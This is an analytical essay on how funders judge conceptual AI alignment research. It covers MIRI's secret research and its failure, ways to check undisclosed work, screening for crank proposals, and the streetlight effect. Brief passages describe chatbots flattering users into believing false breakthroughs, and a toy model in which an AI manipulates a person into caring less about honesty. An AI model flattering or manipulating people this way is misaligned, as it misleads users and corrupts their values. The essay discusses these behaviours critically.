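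Rovelli's distinction makes the dispute less important for a funder, because a grant requires only that an idea be worth exploring, and both he and Dawid think non-empirical arguments can help to show that. But conceptual alignment research does poorly on most of Dawid's grounds. Researchers have proposed many approaches and disagree about which are promising, so nobody can say that only one is left. ARC's contest did search for other solutions to ELK, but not independently of ARC's own ideas. Dewey looked for past success in theories of ideal reasoning and found no clear case.

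Logical induction does better on unexpected explanations, because most of its desirable properties followed from a definition not designed to produce them, much as gravity was discovered in string theory. It probably deserved the attention it got. But gravity is a fact about the world, whereas these properties are what people wanted from an ideal reasoner. The result is a good reason to believe that the definition captures ideal reasoning about mathematics, but a much weaker reason to believe that it describes any machine someone will build.

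### Agreement and time

Mathematics panels seldom have to argue about which problems are worth solving. When the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven unsolved problems in 2000, mathematicians could dispute some of the choices, but hardly anyone thought the Riemann hypothesis was a waste of time. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on whether an applicant has a new idea. Alignment reviewers lack this agreement. MIRI and Open Philanthropy's advisers, for example, could not agree on whether MIRI's problems mattered. As a result, the choice of reviewers often determines the funding decision.

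Reviewers can disagree about a proposal's relevance to AI even when its proofs can be checked, and AI models that write proofs may make this disagreement more prominent. Judging relevance separately from the mathematics would help. A funder could ask mathematicians to judge only whether a proposal is sound and original, as NSF does under intellectual merit, then decide for itself whether the work is relevant to AI and publish its reasons. Applicants would at least know whether they were rejected because of the mathematics or because of the funder's forecast about AI.

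Mathematics funders can also wait a long time for a result to become useful. In 1977 three computer scientists published an encryption method that relied on a theorem Leonhard Euler had proved in the eighteenth century. Alignment funders generally think they have much less time, because a theory that arrives after dangerous systems do may be useless. As an illustration, if there is a 7% chance each year that it becomes too late for new theory to help, a result ready in 5 years has a 70% chance of arriving in time, and one ready in 25 years has a 16% chance. If both would be equally valuable if they arrived in time, the later one has less than a quarter of the expected value of the earlier one.

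Long grants may still make sense under this deadline. On these numbers, a five-year grant to a theorist with a strong record would probably end while her work could still matter, and the HHMI results suggest that she would do more with five secure years than with a series of renewals. The deadline matters more for the choice of problem. A mathematics funder can support a beautiful question that will take another generation to apply, but an alignment funder who does so has to explain why anyone will still be able to use the answer by then.

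## Funding research that the funder cannot read

Expert review, intermediate results and track records all depend on somebody outside the research group being able to read the work. MIRI made this much harder in November 2018, when Soares (2018) announced in *2018 Update* that most of its research would be nondisclosed by default. Results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. MIRI was also asking donors for more money so that it could grow quickly, even though they would see less of the research they were funding.

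### What MIRI withheld and why

The policy mainly affected research that MIRI had begun in 2017, which Soares described only in general terms. Neural networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, are hard to understand, so MIRI was looking for other foundations that would be transparent from the start. Its researchers were writing software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell. Soares said MIRI would not distribute the technical details any time soon. He called the loss of collaboration with outside researchers on the same problems a real drawback, but invited them to get in touch. MIRI could also share a particular finding with a selected group, such as another closed safety team.

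One reason for the policy was that insights about alignment might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares compared two kinds of discovery. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the rounding error can be. This makes calculations safer but no faster. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI should publish its insights widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing could do harm if they were more like probability theory. Soares thought it was very difficult to tell in advance which kind they were, and that publication should therefore be delayed, possibly for a very long time.

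He also thought secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas when they didn't yet know whether the consequences were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. This is weak evidence, because people at a retreat are also away from their usual distractions. But the policy did let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues before worrying about publication.

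MIRI also wanted to spend less time on writing. Soares considered its current work to be at the same stage as Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism, which filled hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Soares thought most scientists could safely wait for the equations.

What a funder can reasonably ask for depends on which reason for not sharing the work matters most. If the worry is that AI developers will use the results, showing them to one discreet expert adds little risk. If writing up the work takes too much time, the expert can visit and talk with the researchers. But if researchers think less freely whenever an outsider will see their work, even one reader could make the research somewhat worse.

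Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to hire people, get feedback and raise money, since donors would find it harder to tell whether the work was worth supporting. He expected these difficulties to be substantial, and said they were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less of a constraint, and MIRI had about a year and a half of expenses in reserve. This is a little worrying for funders, because a group that has enough money to keep its research secret also has less need to convince anyone that the research is going well.

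### What donors could still judge

MIRI opened its annual fundraiser later that month. It told donors that it had hired two of the ten researchers it wanted by the end of 2019, had run eight workshops for computer scientists, and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. The recent public results it listed, such as Sam Eisenstat's proof, were small.

Donors could also look at MIRI's older papers. Soares told readers that if they weren't excited about logical induction, they probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. The older papers helped donors decide whether they liked MIRI's general approach, but not whether the new research was succeeding. Soares also reported that he had solved the original version of a problem about how an agent can trust its successors. The paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", so donors had to rely on his report until then.

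The closest thing to a measure of progress was a set of forecasts in MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, predicted how much progress MIRI would make in each area that year. He later graded the published work on the same scale, where 1 means limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Research area | Predicted | Graded |
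|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How an agent can delegate to successors or helpers it can trust | 2 | 1 |
| How to stop parts of an agent from working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI's public work fell short in three of the five areas. But it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected, and it warned that the grades were not a good guide to its overall progress. MIRI made no public forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose, so its policy of keeping research private had removed one of the few checks that donors had.

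The fundraiser brought in $946,981 from 345 donors, above MIRI's main target of $500,000 but below the $1.2 million it wanted for faster growth. (MIRI's later reviews give slightly higher figures.) Matching schemes provided about 37% of the money, according to MIRI, and some people may have given mainly because their donation would be matched. The total therefore doesn't show that all 345 donors had considered the policy and approved of it.

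One long-standing donor, who published an annual comparison of AI safety charities' research output and budgets, found MIRI's policy of keeping research secret very awkward. In this donor's view, MIRI had published essentially nothing in 2018 apart from a few pieces. Donors who refuse to pay for secret research encourage researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. But an outsider cannot tell whether a group that claims to have important secrets really has them, has failed to produce anything, enjoys believing that its secrets are exciting, or is hiding something bad.

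The donor decided not to give to MIRI that year, citing its lack of disclosure and its large budget and reserves. Some of the money went to a Berkeley research centre whose published work had impressed the donor. Oliver Habryka reached the opposite conclusion when he recommended the LTFF's 2019 grant to MIRI, partly because of its work on logical induction, which predated the policy. Both judged MIRI without seeing its new research, but they disagreed about how much its earlier success should count.

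MIRI's income was 12% lower in 2018 than in 2017, but its nondisclosure policy can explain little of this, because MIRI announced the policy in late November and had received unusually large cryptocurrency donations the year before. The next fundraiser is a slightly better test. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, it raised $601,120 from more than 259 donors, 37% less than in 2018 and well short of the $1 million goal. Some donors may have lost patience with the secrecy, while others may have thought MIRI needed their money less because Open Philanthropy was giving it more.

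### Open Philanthropy's grants in 2019 and 2020

In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added to its three-year 2017 grant to MIRI. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the amount as $2,652,500 over two years, including some money added that November. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended another $7,703,750 over two years, which MIRI (2020) announced as its largest grant to date. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, this gave MIRI about $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget.

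Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* records only $6,243,750 because the other $1.46 million was supposed to come from Ben Delo, co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him, and other funders provided the money.

A committee decided how large both grants should be. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the members as staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. They read the applicants' submissions, met to discuss them, and each voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several grantees. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes. It had found it hard to understand each organisation well enough to oversee it properly, so it hoped that involving more people would make its decisions less idiosyncratic.

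Averaging still gives an enthusiast a lot of influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five members want to give MIRI nothing, nothing, $1 million, $1 million and $8 million. The average is $2 million, although four of the five wanted to give less. That influence is useful if the enthusiast has understood something the others missed. But when the research is secret, the enthusiast may just trust MIRI more than the others do.

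Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic arguments for and against both grants had changed little. It had made those arguments in 2016 and 2017, based largely on work that predated the policy, and its public explanation of the new grants did not mention any assessment of the undisclosed research. The committee may have learned something about that research from MIRI's submissions, but a small donor would have been wrong to assume that Open Philanthropy had checked it thoroughly. Open Philanthropy warned that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had been deeper than they were.

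MIRI came to depend much more on Open Philanthropy, which provided about $1.4 million of the $5.1 million MIRI raised in 2018 and $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI had received by late December 2020. MIRI's secrecy may have contributed by putting off smaller donors. But MIRI's spending had also nearly doubled, to about $7.4 million, and Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it aimed to cover around half of the budget.

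### MIRI's verdict on the undisclosed research

MIRI's general descriptions of the research became less hopeful each year. In 2018, Nate Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and MIRI called that year's progress steady and significant, though considerably slower than it wanted. In December 2019, MIRI still reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

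The verdict applied to the research that began in 2017, and MIRI continued its work on agent foundations. In 2020 it published Cartesian frames, a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment. It also published work on infra-Bayesianism, which is about how to reason when every hypothesis one can consider may be wrong. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative, so a donor who read all of it would still have known very little about the project that failed.

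Soares thought the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline, but he was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others started looking for new approaches. MIRI didn't hold a formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted more solid plans before making its case to donors.

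In 2023 MIRI started working towards an international agreement to halt progress on AI that is smarter than people, because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It expected policy and communications to take priority over research. Donors can read a policy proposal or a book much more easily than undisclosed research. In 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser since 2019 and raised $3,409,437 with matching, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*. That was 56% of its target but the best result in its history. But AI had become a much bigger public issue by then, so we can't attribute the increase to greater openness.

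The failure of the 2017 research is only weak evidence that secrecy was harmful. Soares had expected the policy to deprive MIRI of some useful feedback, of the kind that exposed the faulty proof in 2016, but ambitious research on foundations usually fails anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such projects fail 90% of the time if secrecy harms them and 80% of the time if it doesn't. Someone who initially thought secrecy was 50% likely to be harmful should raise that estimate only to about 53% after seeing one failure. The failure also doesn't refute MIRI's expectation that the policy would speed up its research considerably, because nobody knows how slowly the work would have gone in public.

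The outcome is better evidence about how much to trust a research leader's enthusiasm. Soares knew the work as well as anyone and appears to have been sincere, but he was wrong about how long it would remain promising. To MIRI's credit, he reported the failure publicly. However, MIRI did not explain which ideas had failed or how, so another group could spend years on the same ones. Outsiders also can't tell whether the withheld ideas were dangerous enough for the secrecy to have prevented any harm.

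### Four ways to assess secret work

A funder doesn't have to choose between full publication and blind trust. The table compares four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the funder learns | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A confidential reader whom both sides choose | One expert's opinion of the actual research | The reader's time, a small risk of leaks, and perhaps some of the researchers' freedom to think |
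| Release after a fixed delay | Eventually, everything | Years of waiting, and possible harm if the results are still dangerous |
| Sealed and dated predictions | Whether the researchers can foresee their own progress | Little money, but someone has to check the results |
| Funding on trust for a fixed term | Almost nothing until the end | Up to the whole grant |

A confidential reader is the most informative option. Open Philanthropy in effect used two when Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano assessed logical induction before MIRI wrote it up. For a longer programme, MIRI and the funder could each propose readers and reject the other's choices. The reader would visit twice a year and answer a few agreed questions, such as whether the work is competent, whether it has advanced since the last visit and whether the danger of publishing is real. If this took ten days a year at $1,500 a day, it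 would cost $15,000 a year, about 0.3% of what Open Philanthropy was paying MIRI annually.

It is hard to find a suitable reader, because someone who understands the work well enough to judge it may be a friend of the researchers or share their assumptions. Other experts can't check the reader's opinion, so two confidential readers who don't discuss the work with each other would be better than one, if MIRI would accept both.

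Sealed predictions would have let MIRI continue Garrabrant's forecasts without revealing its research. In January, the researchers would write down what they expected to prove or build by December, add some random characters, and run the document through a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns any text into a short code. MIRI would then publish the code, from which nobody could practically recover the text. In December, MIRI would show the document to the funder or a confidential reader, who could run it through the same function to check that it was the original, because changing even one word would change the code.

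The funder should accept only one sealed forecast for each period, because otherwise the researchers could submit an optimistic one and a pessimistic one, then open whichever came true. Someone outside the team also needs to see the results, or the researchers will be grading themselves. Soares claimed that the new research seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did, and sealed predictions would have been a fair test of this claim. They would not have shown whether the research mattered, because a team can accurately predict unimportant results.

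Delayed release is less useful for deciding on the next grant. If MIRI had published everything after three years, Open Philanthropy would have had at most the earliest results from 2017 when it made its grant in February 2020. Researchers who knew that their notes would become public might also think less freely, even with a three-year delay. Someone also has to make sure that the release happens. The donor who compared charities knew of a result that MIRI had withheld in 2010 for similar reasons. As far as the donor knew, MIRI had never published it and may have forgotten about it.

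A funder can also pay after the work is finished. The same donor planned to start rewarding individual researchers for useful work they had already done. The funder then does not have to trust a researcher's promise, but a researcher with dangerous results would have to reveal them to get paid, and one without savings could not afford to wait.

Open Philanthropy's two-year grants came closest to funding on trust for a fixed term, although the committee did review what MIRI submitted. A fixed term limits how much the funder can lose, but that amount can still be large. The 2020 grant alone would have paid for 64 projects the size of invented proposal B. A secure term may also make researchers more honest. MIRI admitted that the work had largely failed when it still had about a year of Open Philanthropy's money to come. If the next year's salaries had depended on that report, MIRI would have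 had a strong reason to again describe its progress as steady.

For a grant of several million dollars, a confidential reader is worth the small extra cost, and if the grant has a fixed term, the funder can act on the reader's opinion when the term ends. Small donors can't arrange this themselves, but they can ask the largest funder whether anyone qualified has read the research. The funder could answer without revealing any of the results.

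## Telling promising unconventional theories from crank proposals

A confidential reader makes sense for a grant of several million dollars, but a fund that receives fifty applications from strangers, each asking for $30,000 to pursue a new theory of alignment, can't ask an expert to study them all. It has to decide quickly which ones to read carefully. If it is too generous, its experts spend their time on cranks, and if it is too strict, it turns away people with good ideas but no reputation.

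A crank is easier to recognise by how they treat objections and earlier work than by how strange their conclusions are. Some leading mathematicians of Cantor's time thought his work on infinity was absurd. A crank ignores what other people have tried, and keeps repeating a claim after someone has carefully shown why it is wrong.

By this definition, an ordinary mistake doesn't make someone a crank. Around the start of 2008, a mathematician claimed to have a fast method for deciding whether two networks have the same structure, a famous open problem. If sound, his approach would also have quickly solved thousands of problems that most experts believe have no fast solution. He withdrew the claim as soon as a bug was found, and Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), still called him a serious mathematician with an interesting approach. MIRI's researchers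 also met this standard in 2016, when they conceded that a proof was too loose and posted the missing steps.

A funder reading someone's first application hasn't yet seen how that person handles objections. It can guess from the text, or raise an objection and read the answer.

### Two lists of warning signs

The best-known list of signs of a crank theory is partly a joke. *The Crackpot Index* (John Baez, 1998) scores supposedly revolutionary theories in physics, and a higher score is worse. It adds 3 points for a contradiction, for example, and 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo. Caldwell adapted the list for claims about prime numbers in *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, which subtracts 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area.

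Aaronson wrote his list for mathematics and computer science. He wanted to decide within ten minutes, from the text alone, whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading.

| List | Signs that concern content | Signs that concern manner |
|---|---|---|
| Baez | Contradictions; new terms without a proper definition; no testable predictions | Words in capitals; misspelled names of physicists; talk of a conspiracy |
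| Aaronson | Misunderstanding the question; conflict with a known impossibility result; no use of earlier work; techniques too weak for the problem | Not using TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics; pages of textbook material; talk of deep philosophical implications |

One of Aaronson's best signs that a proof is wrong is that the same argument would also prove something known to be false. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every 3SAT puzzle, but nobody has proved it. Programmers already have a fast method for a simpler kind of puzzle, 2SAT. If a proof that 3SAT has no fast method would also apply to 2SAT, the proof must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without finding the faulty step. Reviewers can do the same in alignment by checking whether an argument that some system is safe would also apply to a system that everyone agrees is dangerous.

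Impossibility results also save time. Aaronson once spent four months proving one, and it later let him reject a paper or two without reading them. The 2025 theorem on corrigible agents could likewise let funders reject any proposal that contradicts it, but alignment has far fewer such theorems than computer science.

Only a reader who knows the field can judge the signs in a paper's content, and such readers can disagree. In 2002 three computer scientists published a correct paper giving the first fast method that is guaranteed to tell whether a number is prime. One of Aaronson's commenters thought the paper would have failed three of Aaronson's tests, including the one about weak techniques. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it and a good reason why nobody had thought of it before.

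Anyone can check the signs based on an author's manner, but they are less fair. Aaronson estimated that the TeX test catches at least 60% of false claims of a breakthrough, but it would also have excluded David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing. Baez's points are not serious weights either. An author who begins by mentioning ten years of solitary work gets 20 points, while one who refuses to correct a contradiction gets fewer than 10. Mentioning one's education adds 10 points, and mentioning time in a psychiatric hospital adds 30. Many independent alignment researchers work alone, and grant forms usually ask about education, so a funder who used these signs would mostly penalise people for being isolated, ill or honest.

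Funders also need to be careful when applying some of the content signs to conceptual research. Baez's heaviest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without testable predictions, but a new definition of corrigibility may not predict the result of any experiment. ARC would get 10 penalty points for using "mechanistic" without a formal definition, even though it openly admits the gap, and an author who knows where the gaps are is much more promising than one who hasn't noticed them.

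### Applications the LTFF turned down

The LTFF rarely explains its rejections publicly, but one of its grantmakers has described several, changing some details to hide the applicants' identities. In one case, an academic proposed safety research in a field that none of the fund's managers knew, and claimed that the line of research was new. The grantmaker asked around until they found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said it was a common one. The research could still have been useful, because a familiar method may be new to AI safety, but the fund needed only one well-chosen expert to find out that the applicant's claim of novelty was wrong.

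Another application was full of buzzwords and had a few endorsements from people in the field. The grantmaker and their colleagues read it carefully and discussed it, but couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful but not necessarily safer. The endorsements didn't help, because an endorser can admire an applicant without being able to explain the project.

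A third applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety from an academic perspective that is very rare in the field. An acquaintance of the grantmaker thought the applicant's published work lacked rigour by the usual standards of the discipline, but didn't know the applicant's own subfield. This is weaker evidence than in the first case, because the rarer the perspective, the more likely the available expert is to come from a neighbouring subfield and apply the wrong standard.

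The fund also rejected someone who had produced nothing with an earlier grant, not even negative results, and had not explained why. This is a worse sign in a theorist than having no theorem. The mathematician in the renewal example had no theorem after a year, but she could show which definitions she had rejected and why.

The grantmaker chose these cases partly to illustrate risks, so they are not typical. Most rejected applications simply had too little expected benefit for the money. The grantmaker also described having some minor worries about an applicant whose project another funder paid for without the same checks. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the worries came true.

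Other donors sometimes backed a project because they were confident that the LTFF would fund it, when the LTFF had already rejected it. A theorist who has another donor's money has therefore not necessarily passed any funder's evaluation. The LTFF generally doesn't give applicants detailed reasons for its decisions, so a promising theorist who explained an idea badly may explain it just as badly to the next funder.

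### Theories written with chatbots

Chatbots can correct spelling and typeset equations in seconds, so many of the older signs of a crank proposal that depended on presentation are now almost useless. Chatbots also encourage people to write theories. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (Mills, 2025) addresses readers who believe that they and a chatbot have discovered a new framework for AI alignment, often one involving evolution or recursion. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the chatbots very good at inferring what a particular person wants to hear. Someone who writes like a researcher close to a discovery will therefore probably get encouragement. Mills warns that a paper written with a chatbot in this way reads the same whether the idea is valuable or worthless.

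LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, has been dealing with such papers since at least 2025. That July, Raemon, a moderator, estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting descriptions of an emergent or recursive process that they had discovered with a chatbot. Another moderator's count suggested an average closer to 8 a day, up from less than 1 earlier. The moderators had about 30 new users to process each morning and were probably rejecting more than three quarters of them for low-quality AI writing.

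These numbers come from one website, and chatbots were sending people there. One user asked several chatbots where to post such a theory, and all of them suggested LessWrong. A funder therefore can't use the counts to estimate how many of its applications come about in the same way.

Eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer of these submissions but more that looked plausible. The submitters often said they had spent months running machine learning experiments with a chatbot. The experiments sounded reasonable at a glance, but the submitters usually didn't explain why the results should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these submissions were legitimate. Submissions like these are a bigger problem for funders than the earlier ones, because a reviewer can reject an obviously confused manifesto in a minute but may need hours to find out that a competent-looking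 experiment has no point.

The forum first responded with *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), which barred new users from submitting any text written by AI. Established users were supposed to spend at least one minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted writing and to vouch for all of it. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026) requires authors to use labelled blocks for any text that a language model has written or heavily edited. Software rejects posts that contain too much unlabelled AI text. Authors may still use a model to find facts or develop arguments if they write the text themselves.

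The moderators' main reason was that readers should be able to ask an author why they are so confident in a claim. If a chatbot wrote the sentence, the author may discover that they aren't confident in it at all. A funder has the same interest, but it can find out by talking to the applicant, so it has less need to ban chatbot-written text.

Such a ban would also lead funders to judge proposals by another feature of their style, which would harm some applicants. Mills sympathised with people who use chatbots because English is their second language, but still advised them to submit broken English because readers had become so suspicious of AI prose. A funder could instead let these applicants write in their own language and arrange the translation itself.

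*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the LessWrong user eggsyntax, gives the most detailed advice to authors. It recommends that they first show the theory to a different model that knows nothing about them, without saying it is their own, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They should then test a specific prediction in an experiment, and finally write the shortest and clearest version they can. If the new model is critical, authors will be tempted to show its answer to the original chatbot, which will probably explain the criticism away. Authors who do this repeatedly can end up behaving like cranks while believing they have considered every objection.

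But eggsyntax also warned against dismissing an idea because a language model helped with it. This warning matters more now that an AI model has disproved a conjecture by Erdős.

The second step does not suit most conceptual research, and eggsyntax made an exception for pure mathematics. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments on the guidance that scientists often do useful work without a testable hypothesis, such as explaining existing results more simply. He thought it fairer to ask whether authors know the state of the art in the field they claim to have advanced. Another commenter recommended asking a model for earlier work on the same idea, since models agree too readily that something is new.

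In the same discussion, someone who had been developing a theory with a chatbot's help wrote that reading the guidance left them feeling "crushed and humiliated". They wrote to experts, who never replied, and then decided to prepare a paper for peer review because a referee would at least have to read it. Neither we nor the theory's author can tell from the experts' silence whether the theory was any good, because experts overwhelmed with nonsense ignore good and bad theories alike.

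### Five cheap tests

A funder can give such people a fairer hearing by asking every unconventional applicant to do the same five things:

1. State the main claim in a few plain sentences, without any new terms.
2. Name the closest earlier work and explain what the proposal adds.
3. Derive one consequence that could turn out to be false. It can be mathematical and need not involve an experiment.
4. Work through the smallest example in which the theory says something interesting.
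5. Answer one strong objection that the reviewer has chosen.

The first two take an applicant an afternoon, and a reviewer can stop as soon as an answer is hopeless. Applicants can use a chatbot for all five, so it is best to do the last one in conversation. The funder is paying for the applicant's judgement over the next year, and a polished written reply may show little of it.

Suppose an applicant has invented a theory called recursive resonance and writes that alignment "emerges when human and machine value manifolds achieve mutual coherence under recursive reflection". When asked to put this plainly, the applicant explains that a person and an AI system each describe their values, then each moves a little towards the other, and they repeat this until neither changes. At that point, the applicant says, they have the same values, so the system is aligned.

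This is much better, because a reviewer can now disagree with it. The applicant doesn't know of any earlier work, but the reviewer knows that in 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described how a group can reach a consensus by repeatedly averaging its members' opinions. The applicant reads about this model and says that applying it to AI alignment is new.

For the third test, the applicant derives that the system should end up close to the person's original values. If it doesn't, the system and the person may still agree, but the system hasn't learned what the person originally wanted.

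The smallest example has only one value, a number from 0 to 100 for how strongly to favour honesty over comfort. The person starts at 80 and the system at 20. In each round the person moves 30% of the way towards the system, and the system moves 10% of the way towards the person. After one round they are at 62 and 26. Because the person moves three times as far in every round, they cover three quarters of the original gap of 60, and both settle at 35. Under the theory, this system counts as aligned, although the two came to agree mostly because it persuaded the person to care less about honesty.

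The reviewer then objects that a manipulative system could always win by being more stubborn. One kind of applicant answers that resonance happens at a deeper level, which numbers can't capture. Another accepts the objection and tries a version in which only the system may change its position. The person and the system now settle at 80, but the applicant notices that the system is just copying the person's values, and that the person can't learn anything from it. The applicant decides that the real question is which changes of mind a person would approve of.

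Both applicants could have sent the same application, and the original theory is wrong in either case. The first has abandoned the plain claim from the first test to keep the theory, and the funder can stop reviewing the application there. The second has found an old and difficult problem, which is less exciting than a solution to alignment but could be a reasonable subject for a small grant.

Some good deconfusion projects would have trouble passing the third test because they don't yet have a claim. Researchers can still offer a small example in which the usual concepts go wrong. For instance, someone in 1700 might have noticed only that subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation can give 8 = 0. That would have been a good reason to look for a theory of infinity, even though the person didn't have one yet.

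### How many of the theories that pass are sound

Even a good screen lets through many bad theories if most applications are bad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 of every 100 unconventional proposals are sound, and that the five tests pass 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, 30 are sound and 24 of those pass. Of the 970 others, 97 pass. Only about one in five of the 121 proposals that pass is sound.

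Chatbots could change this result by increasing the number of bad proposals, by making them harder to detect, or both.

| Situation | Sound proposals that pass | Unsound proposals that pass | Share of passing proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970 unsound proposals, 10% pass | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| 2,910 unsound proposals, 10% pass | 24 | 291 | 8% |
| 970 unsound proposals, 20% pass | 24 | 194 | 11% |
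| 2,910 unsound proposals, 20% pass | 24 | 582 | 4% |

In the first row, the screen raises the share of sound proposals from 3% to 20% and reduces the experts' reading from 1,000 proposals to 121. If the experts then pass 80% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones, about 19 sound and 10 unsound proposals remain, so about two thirds are sound. This assumes that the experts make different mistakes from the first reviewers, but a theory that got past the first reviewers because it is vague may well confuse the experts too.

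The screen also rejects 6 of the 30 sound proposals. A funder can recover some of them by letting rejected applicants reapply if they address the test they failed. The funder would have to tell applicants which test that was, but this takes one sentence and reveals nothing private about them.

### When to offer a trial grant

If experts are scarce, the funder can instead pay for a short trial. Suppose 100 proposals have passed the screen and 20 are sound, as in the first row. Giving all 100 a full grant of $120,000 would cost $12 million, or $600,000 for each sound proposal.

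Now suppose the funder first gives each applicant $5,000 for a few weeks' work, and that 80% of the sound projects and 10% of the unsound ones do well enough to continue. The trials cost $500,000. The funder then spends $2.88 million on 24 full grants, 16 of them to sound projects. In total it spends about $211,000 per sound project funded, roughly a third as much as before, but it rejects four sound projects after the trials.

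The saving depends on whether the trial can distinguish sound projects from unsound ones. If 60% of the unsound projects also continued, each sound theory would cost about $511,000, and the saving would hardly justify the delay and the four lost projects. A new theorem usually takes more than a few weeks, so the funder shouldn't ask for one. It could instead ask the resonance applicant to find out whether any simple rule about approved changes of mind excludes the stubborn system without also forbidding honest advice. A capable person would probably learn something about that in a month, even if only that the obvious rules all fail.

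A trial is also a bad idea if the research could do serious harm. In a discussion of the LTFF's rejections, someone from another funder imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth nothing. Funding all 100 would have a total value of +600, so careful selection would matter less than finding the one success. If two were worth +1,000 each and three −1,000 each, the total would be −1,000. Most theoretical alignment research looks more like the first case, because a wrong definition mainly wastes time. The LTFF applicant's project that resembled capabilities research could have been closer to the second, and $5,000 would have been enough to start it.

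## The argument that funders reward what is easy to measure

A funder that ends a theorist's trial because it produced nothing is usually making a sensible decision, but John Wentworth thinks that many such decisions have helped to fill the field with people working on the wrong problems. The LTFF began to support his work on abstraction in 2019. *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he published in December 2024, makes this argument and opens with an old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The joke gave its name to the streetlight effect, which means working where progress is easy to see, whether or not the important problem lies there.

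### Alice and Bob

Wentworth's explanation is mainly about who stays in the field:

1. Two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a short grant or a place in a training programme.
2. Alice spends a few months on ELK, the problem of getting a system to report what it knows. Bob spends them on debate between AI systems.
3. Alice learns why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to attack it, and moves to AI governance. If she carries on instead, she may burn out, or her funders may correctly notice that she has no results and stop paying her.
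4. Bob has some small but tangible results. He feels that he is making progress, so he continues, and funders renew his grant.
5. After this has happened many times, most of the remaining researchers work on easier problems.

Funders reward researchers for making progress, which is easy to see, because they can't easily tell whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely.

Rewarding what is easy to measure can have a large effect even if every funder treats theory and experiments alike. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 theorists and 1,000 experimenters start with one-year grants, and funders renew any grant that has produced a clear result. If 20% of the theorists and 80% of the experimenters produce one, funders renew the grants of 200 theorists and 800 experimenters.

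| Renewal rounds | Theorists left | Experimenters left | Theorists' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 640 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 1.5% |

None of these funders prefers experiments, and their published aims could truthfully promise equal treatment. But the calculation leaves out the value of the research, so the table would be the same if theory were worthless or if one of the 992 theorists who left would have solved alignment. Wentworth accepts this, and notes that under his model the easy problems could be the right ones.

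He therefore needs a separate argument that they are the wrong ones. He did not give one in the essay, but referred readers to his earlier posts and to one by Soares. Soares thinks most current research neglects the "sharp left turn", his term for a point at which a system's abilities start to work in many new areas but its alignment does not carry over. If Soares is right, Bob's results on today's models may tell us little about the systems that matter most.

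How much the field loses also depends on whether funders can recognise early which theorists will succeed. If 50 of the 1,000 theorists would eventually have succeeded but looked like everyone else in their first years, on average fewer than one of them would still have funding after three rounds. A funder that could identify those 50 at the first renewal could drop the other 950 without losing anyone who would have succeeded.

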